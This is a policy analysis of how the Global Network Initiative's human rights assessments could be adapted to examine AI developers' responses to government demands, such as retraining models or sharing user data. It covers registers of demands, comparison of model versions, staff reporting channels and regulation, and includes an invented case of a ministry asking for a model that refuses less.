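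Even outside classified work, an assessor who holds records of state demands is an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models, but it still had two security incidents this year, which it disclosed in August (METR, 2026). In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its network that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would probably try harder to get a list of users that the FBI was investigating. Assessors can avoid creating a second copy of such files by reading them on the company's own screens, as some GNI assessors have done.

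An assessor with a security clearance could check some things that no outsider can check now. The assessor could compare the blacked-out oversight section of OpenAI's Pentagon contract with the company's public statements, or see whether lawyers had contested a secret surveillance order. But GNI's reviewers would have no clearance, so the assessor could give them little beyond an unclassified opinion, and they would have to trust it.

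Security clearance would not do much to help an assessor examine how the military uses Claude Gov, because Anthropic itself cannot see the military's prompts. To learn whether the Pentagon respected the two limits while they were in force, the assessor would have to work inside the Pentagon.

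## What the cases share, and what an assessment of an AI developer would need

Assessing many of the disputes since 2004 required both technical access like that of the researchers inside OpenAI and a human rights standard like that of the Global Network Initiative (GNI).

An outside assessment needs a record of the government's demand, lawful access to that record, a standard for the company's response, a way to check what the company did, and someone who can act on a bad finding.

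| Case | Recorded? | Lawful to see? | Standard? | Could an assessor check? | Who could act? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and Shi Tao's email, 2004 | Yes | Unclear | Only Yahoo's own policy | Yes | Congress | GNI did not exist |
| Yahoo's email scanner, 2015 | Yes, as a classified order | No | Yes | Partly, from code changes | GNI's board | Secrecy |
| Google's Dragonfly, 2017–18 | No known demand | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the privacy review | GNI's board | Scope |
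| Telenor in Myanmar, 2021 | Yes | Probably, at some risk to staff | Yes | Yes | GNI's board, later the courts | Leverage |
| Nokia and Russian interception | The sales, not the interceptions | Sales files only | Partly | Sales only | GNI's board | Evidence |
| Warrant for two ChatGPT prompts, 2025 | Yes | Yes, after the court unsealed it | Yes | Yes | A court | Leverage |
| Turkey's order on Grok, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The posts, and partly the model | A court | Evidence |
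| The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits, 2026 | Yes, in emails | Unclassified parts | For surveillance only | The negotiation, not the use | The courts | Scope |
| The Pentagon and OpenAI's refusal rates, 2026 | At least in a draft | Unclassified parts | None settled | Only by testing the model | Nobody outside | Evidence |
| Export order on Fable and Mythos, 2026 | The letter, perhaps not the calls | Yes | A loose fit | Yes | The courts and Congress | Scope |
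| Reported NSA request on cryptography, 2026 | Not known | Not known | None settled | Perhaps, from internal messages | Nobody outside | Secrecy |

### Where the design worked and where it failed

GNI's method suits a written demand that cites a law and names an account or a post. The Turkish court order was such a demand, and the warrant in Maine came close. An assessor can read the demand, compare it with the company's reply and apply the three-part test. In the Turkish case, an assessor would have found it harder to work out why xAI had also changed Grok's hidden instructions.

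Secrecy was the main obstacle in only two of the eleven cases, but that count probably understates the problem. All eleven became public through a leak, a lawsuit, a court document or an announcement, so the list omits cases that stayed secret. Choosing the main obstacle for the last column also took some judgement, since most cases involved several.

Scope was a problem in each case, for different reasons. Dragonfly involved no known demand, so there was nothing for a review of demands to examine. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, and one of the two limits they argued about concerned weapons, which GNI's principles on free expression and privacy do not cover. The Fable order took a general-purpose tool away from businesses as well as from people who used it to write or do research.

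Where an assessor would have lacked evidence, the company often had it, but in a department that an assessor of government demands had no reason to visit. xAI's engineers knew why they had changed Grok's instructions, and OpenAI's engineers could presumably measure how often the military's model refuses requests. Nokia is the exception, because Russian rules prohibited logging the interceptions.

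A redesigned assessment would help least with the problem of leverage. Telenor's employees faced an army, and the heaviest penalty GNI can impose is loss of membership. A better report would not have changed that, but it could have established whether Telenor used the freedom it had, for example by storing less data before the coup. OpenAI handled the Maine warrant outside GNI's system, so GNI had no way to correct the company's response.

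### GNI's brief on government interventions in AI

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) began adapting its principles to AI before most of these demands arrived. In October 2025 it published a policy brief by a working group that included Google, Meta and various civil society organisations. The group sorted government interventions into five kinds, at three stages in the life of an AI system. The examples below are real cases that GNI cites, except for the threat to make a company change its model, which GNI describes only in general terms.

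| Kind of intervention | Infrastructure (chips, data centres, data) | Development (training and testing) | Deployment (use by the public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Export controls on advanced chips | China's licensing of models before release | Blocks on certain AI services in Russia, Turkey and China |
| Non-binding guidance | Britain's AI Growth Zones | Australia's AI ethics principles | The US government's voluntary risk framework |
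| Investment | India's plan for its own AI chip | Government money for models in local languages | South Korea's AI vouchers for smaller businesses |
| Buying and using AI | Chinese and Russian preferences for local chips in state purchases | Chile's standards for public-sector AI projects | The US order on "woke AI" |
| Informal pressure | Chinese officials urging companies to buy local chips | Threats of regulation to make a company change its model | A state attorney general's threat to investigate AI companies for alleged political bias |

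Nearly all the demands of 2026 fit this scheme. The Pentagon pressured Anthropic through procurement, the order on Fable was a binding rule, and the request for a limited release of GPT-5.6 was informal. Some of GNI's advice to governments also looks sound in hindsight. GNI had advised them to aim export controls at particular uses instead of whole countries, whereas the Fable order excluded all foreigners. Four months before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, GNI also warned that unclear expectations combined with heavy penalties were more likely to harm rights.

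However, the scheme is too broad to serve as an assessor's checklist. GNI counts energy policy, research grants and international conferences as interventions because they all influence AI. If a company logged everything in this sense, a government request for someone's conversations would be hard to find among the company's subsidy applications. An assessor needs the narrower concept of a state demand, meaning something officials want this particular company to do.

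GNI comes closer to that in the Global Network Initiative's *AI Governance Annex*, where it takes its principles one at a time and explains what each requires of a company that makes or offers AI. The company should:

- record government interventions related to its AI services, check them against the three-part test, interpret them narrowly and challenge disproportionate ones;
- have a policy for officials who put nothing in writing;
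- give its board regular reports on the risks, and train the relevant staff;
- tell users, where the law allows, when a government asks for their data or restricts the service;
- assess the human rights risks of collecting and keeping data for training;
- include AI services in its GNI assessments "where relevant".

Anthropic's announcement of the Fable order would satisfy the rule on notifying users. The rule would be harder to apply if an official quietly removed a customer from OpenAI's list of early partners, because the customer might not count as a user yet.

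The annex leaves most questions about altered models open. A request to retrain a model is plainly an intervention, so the company should record it and interpret it narrowly. But GNI does not specify whether the developer must keep the earlier version, who should test the difference, how large a change must be to count, or what to tell users when the model's answers change. It also assigns the duty to inform users to deployers, the companies that offer a model to the public. Anthropic is both developer and deployer of its own chatbot, but when another company builds an app on Claude, that company may not know that a government asked Anthropic for a change.

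GNI advised governments to be especially careful about rules on what goes into a model and what comes out, because retraining is difficult and the harm may be hard to undo. It did not give companies or assessors equivalent advice.

*GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, the Global Network Initiative's summary for companies, also recommends that AI safety staff take part when a company assesses a government demand, which would help with altered models. Yahoo's executives left out the security team that could have spotted the scanner's flaw. An AI developer's safety staff are probably the people best able to explain what a model with fewer refusals would let a ministry do.

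### Which AI developers belong to GNI

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the five most vocal major developers. As of December 2026, Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to GNI, which Pielemeier runs. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on GNI's list of companies due for assessment in the current round.

Google completed its fifth Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment in 2025 and Meta its fourth. Microsoft's took place in 2026, and GNI plans to report on that year's assessments in 2027. GNI lists AI as one of four themes of the 2025 assessments, which looked at how companies check AI for human rights risks and how they respond when governments intervene in it. GNI gives the example of Zoom, which carries out privacy assessments of its AI features. Assessors have therefore begun to look at AI services,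 but this doesn't establish that any of them tested Google's or Meta's models for changes made at a government's request, and the annex contained no instruction to do so.

Google and Meta do have procedures through which such a request could reach the top of the company. Google has made its human rights council part of a wider compliance council, and Meta's staff can escalate a problem to the chief executive. These procedures help only if the person at the top is willing to refuse, and Yahoo's chief executive reportedly approved the scanner.

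### The odds of finding a secret demand

GNI suggests that four of the eight case studies in an assessment concern specific government demands. Suppose a developer received 1,000 demands during the assessment period, including one secret order that someone outside the company ought to examine. An assessor who picked four files at random would have a 0.4% chance of including that order. For a 50% chance, the assessor would have to read 500 files.

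A sample is more likely to include a mishandled demand if the company mishandled more of them. If it mishandled ten of the 1,000 demands, four random files would include at least one of the ten about 3.9% of the time. The assessor would need to read 67 files for an even chance of seeing one, and about 260 for a 95% chance. All these figures assume that the mishandled demands are among the files the assessor samples from. If the law keeps a demand from the assessor, or nobody logged it as a demand, the chance of finding it is zero however many files the assessor reads.

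Instead of picking cases at random, GNI takes many of them from outsiders' suggestions. This works far better than random selection for a known controversy, such as the Turkish order on Grok, but outsiders can't suggest a demand they have never heard of. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes how the Oversight Board tried to find out about such demands. Asare-Kyei sits on the board, which Meta created and funds to advise it on content decisions. In the summer of 2026, the board filed freedom of information requests in five countries, asking how officials press AI companies to change chatbots' answers or disclose what users typed. The authorities declined every request. The refusals don't prove that there were such demands, but they leave outsiders with few cases to suggest.

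Sorting the demands before choosing which to review would help more than drawing a larger sample. If the company keeps a one-line entry for each of the 1,000 demands, an assessor could read all the entries in about 17 hours, at a minute each. Perhaps 40 would show a warning sign, such as a missing legal basis, a secrecy clause or a request to change the product. If the secret order is among those 40, an assessor who reads four of their files at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and one who reads all 40 is certain to find it.

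This is a realistic amount of work even for OpenAI, which counted 794 requests in the first half of 2026. The assessor should still draw some files at random from the unmarked entries, because a company that wanted to hide something would make its entry sound routine.

### An invented case: a ministry wants fewer refusals

An interior ministry uses a developer's model to translate and summarise documents. At a progress meeting, an official complains that the model keeps refusing questions about "persons of interest". He asks for a version that refuses less and asks the developer to keep the request confidential, but cites no law. A sales manager agrees. Two engineers retrain a copy of the model, and the ministry has it within two months. Nobody tells the lawyers who handle police warrants. A year later the developer, a GNI member, is due for assessment.

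| Stage of the GNI assessment | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope | The assessor's contract covers the public chatbot, not products for governments | Needs change |
| Process review | Company policy requires a written legal basis and a record, but the sales team thinks this applies only to police requests | Needs change |
| Choosing the cases | The company proposes other cases, and no outsider knows about this one | Fails |
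| Opening the file | The company can withhold it because of a confidentiality clause, but must admit to withholding something | Needs change; fails if the file is classified |
| Documents and interviews | The sales manager, the engineers and the meeting notes are all available | Usable |
| Judging the demand | The three-part test applies | Usable |
| Checking the model | The assessor has only the engineers' description of what they changed | Fails |
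| Editing the report | The company can remove any non-public fact | Needs change |
| Verdict | The committee votes and the board can intervene | Usable |
| Publication | The public gets a verdict and a summary without the case | Needs change |
| Correction | The company writes a plan and reports on its progress | Usable |

The assessors would most likely never examine this demand, because nobody would choose the case. But suppose one of the engineers mentions the ministry's version in an interview about something else.

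The assessor could then make good progress. The demand fails on legality because the official cited no law and "persons of interest" could mean anyone. Preventing crime would be a legitimate aim, if that was the ministry's aim. The ministry did not establish necessity, because it never showed which lawful tasks the ordinary model had prevented. The developer could have asked for a list of the refused requests, and perhaps allowed translation of documents about suspects while still refusing to compile profiles of them. An assessor would expect the file to contain a record that the developer asked for this list, and the name of someone outside the sales team who approved the developer's answer to the ministry.

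The engineers say, and may believe, that they removed "unnecessary refusals". The assessor cannot tell whether the model will now also help an official locate a journalist, and GNI's template includes no test that would show this.

When the company edits the report, it has good reason to conceal the country and the ministry, because it has local staff to protect, but much less reason to delete the fact that it retrained a model for a security agency without any review. GNI could let a company disguise details but require that every modification demand the assessor examined stay in the report in some form. Otherwise the reviewers might vote without knowing about a demand.

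Even then the verdict could be favourable, because the test in the Global Network Initiative's *The Assessment Toolkit* (2025) is still good faith and improvement. A board could reasonably decide that one lapse by a sales manager does not outweigh sound procedures elsewhere, and recommend that the developer extend its rules to contracts. The developer would then answer the next ministry more carefully, but nothing in the process would require it to withdraw the version it had already supplied.

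### A register of every state demand

The easiest fix is to keep a single log of everything officials ask the company to do, whoever receives the request. GNI already calls for such records in its annex. A developer would have to log contract clauses, remarks at meetings, and requests about who may use a model, as well as police requests. Each entry would give the date, the agency, the employee who received the request, what officials wanted, the legal basis, the decision and who made it. If the request led to a change in a model, the entry would also identify the versions before and after the change.

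At 15 minutes each, logging OpenAI's 794 requests would have taken about 200 hours over six months, and its legal staff presumably do much of that work already. Informal demands would take more work, mainly in training staff and arguing about what counts. A bug report from a government customer, for example, doesn't need to be logged. A workable rule might require an entry whenever an official's request affects refusals, monitoring, political answers or access.

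The strongest objection to a register is that hackers, litigants or another government might obtain it and see every government's sensitive requests. Leaving out users' names reduces the harm. Staff might also respond to a register by putting less in writing, as Google's executives reportedly did during Dragonfly. A register cannot prevent that, but an assessor who found an altered model with no matching entry could ask the developer to explain it.

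Companies could publish totals from the register, but they may not do so voluntarily. Ranking Digital Rights found that only three of the twelve telecom companies it assessed (MTN, Telefónica and Telenor) disclosed how many shutdown demands they received, even though a shutdown is hard to hide from the people it cuts off.

### Comparing model versions

A register contains only what people wrote down, so to find out what they built, an assessor needs to put the same questions to the model before and after the change and to see the training records. The pilots at OpenAI suggest that developers will allow some of this, and Ranking Digital Rights' draft standards for generative AI also suggest this.

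A comparison has to break the results down by subject. In the invented case, suppose the assessor tries 1,000 requests, and refusals fall from 120 to 108. An ordinary update could cause that drop. But suppose 20 of the requests were about locating a named person, and refusals among those fell from 15 to 3. The whole drop then comes from the one subject the ministry cared about, which makes routine improvement a poor explanation.

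Running the questions costs little. The developer would have to keep old versions of the model and training records for the two or three years between assessments, and pay a specialist for perhaps a few weeks of work. The assessor doesn't need a copy of the weights, because the developer can run both versions on its own computers while the assessor chooses the questions and watches.

The main objection is that a comparison cannot show why a model changed. An assessor who looks for political differences will find some that no government requested, and might miss a change on a subject nobody thought to test. Comparison therefore works best after a register entry, a missing approval or an employee has pointed to a particular version.

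The Global Network Initiative (GNI) would also have to decide which changes need this treatment. According to GNI, Meta already uses formal thresholds to decide when a human rights risk needs further assessment. A developer could set similar thresholds. Any change made for a government would count, however small. Other changes would count if they shifted refusals or answers on political subjects by more than a set amount.

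### Assessors with security clearance

A security clearance would let an assessor read some of what is now secret under US law, but getting one would be slow and expensive. Few people understand both human rights law and model training and could also qualify for clearance.

The worse problem is that the government would in effect choose its own examiner, and readers might trust an opinion that GNI's reviewers could not check.

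For now, it would be more honest for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) to give no opinion on classified demands and to say so beside the verdict. The assessor could still check the company's encryption, as Human Rights Watch proposed in 2014. Governments could let an official inspector review the rest. GNI's brief asks governments that use AI to analyse personal data to accept independent oversight, and an inspector with that authority could read the agency's reasons as well as the company's reply.

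### A safe way for staff to report

Two engineers and a sales manager knew about the invented ministry's version. Any of them could have told the assessors which case to choose in one short message. People inside Google and Yahoo also knew about their companies' cases long before any outsider did.

GNI includes grievance mechanisms in its annex, and its brief describes them as a way for users to report harm. A developer's employees need a separate channel. Their reports should go to someone the company does not pay, perhaps a member of GNI's staff, who would tell the assessor what a report is about but not who made it. The company would promise in writing not to punish anyone for using the channel and confirm that its confidentiality agreements don't apply to these reports. Running the channel might take a part-time lawyer, a secure messaging system, and time spent on mistaken or spiteful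 reports.

Classified work is again the main obstacle. An employee who told GNI about a secret order could go to prison, and someone unaware of this might trust a channel advertised as safe. The instructions would have to make clear at the start that the promise of protection binds only the employer, and that the state could still prosecute. For classified matters, staff would need an official route, such as a government inspector.

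### A regulator's backing

None of this binds a developer that stays out of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). A law could require the largest developers to keep a register, preserve old model versions and give an assessor access to both, and it could fine anyone who misleads the assessor. GNI already recommends that governments consider mandatory human rights assessments for AI. It also notes that California has placed transparency, safety and accountability duties on frontier developers. New legislation could build on those duties.

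The developers say they want regulation, but when Pielemeier and colleagues compared the public positions of the five leading companies, they found a variety of proposals without clear rules. A new law would take years to write and enforce, and large companies would bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

The strongest objection is that the regulator is part of a government, and the assessment examines how companies respond to governments. The US Commerce Department, which issued the order on Fable, would have a conflict of interest in judging whether Anthropic had resisted it firmly enough. One answer is for the law to guarantee records and access, and for a body without government members, such as GNI's board, to judge how the company responded.

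Legislators would probably still exempt national security, which in the United States could remove the Pentagon and the NSA from the assessment. The EU could pass a law without that exemption and apply it to developers that operate there, but that law might require OpenAI to show an assessor an order that American law forbids it to reveal.

Large customers could act sooner than any legislature. A bank or hospital group could make a GNI assessment a condition of its contract with a developer, as companies already ask suppliers for security audits. But few would give up the best available model because its maker declined to be assessed.
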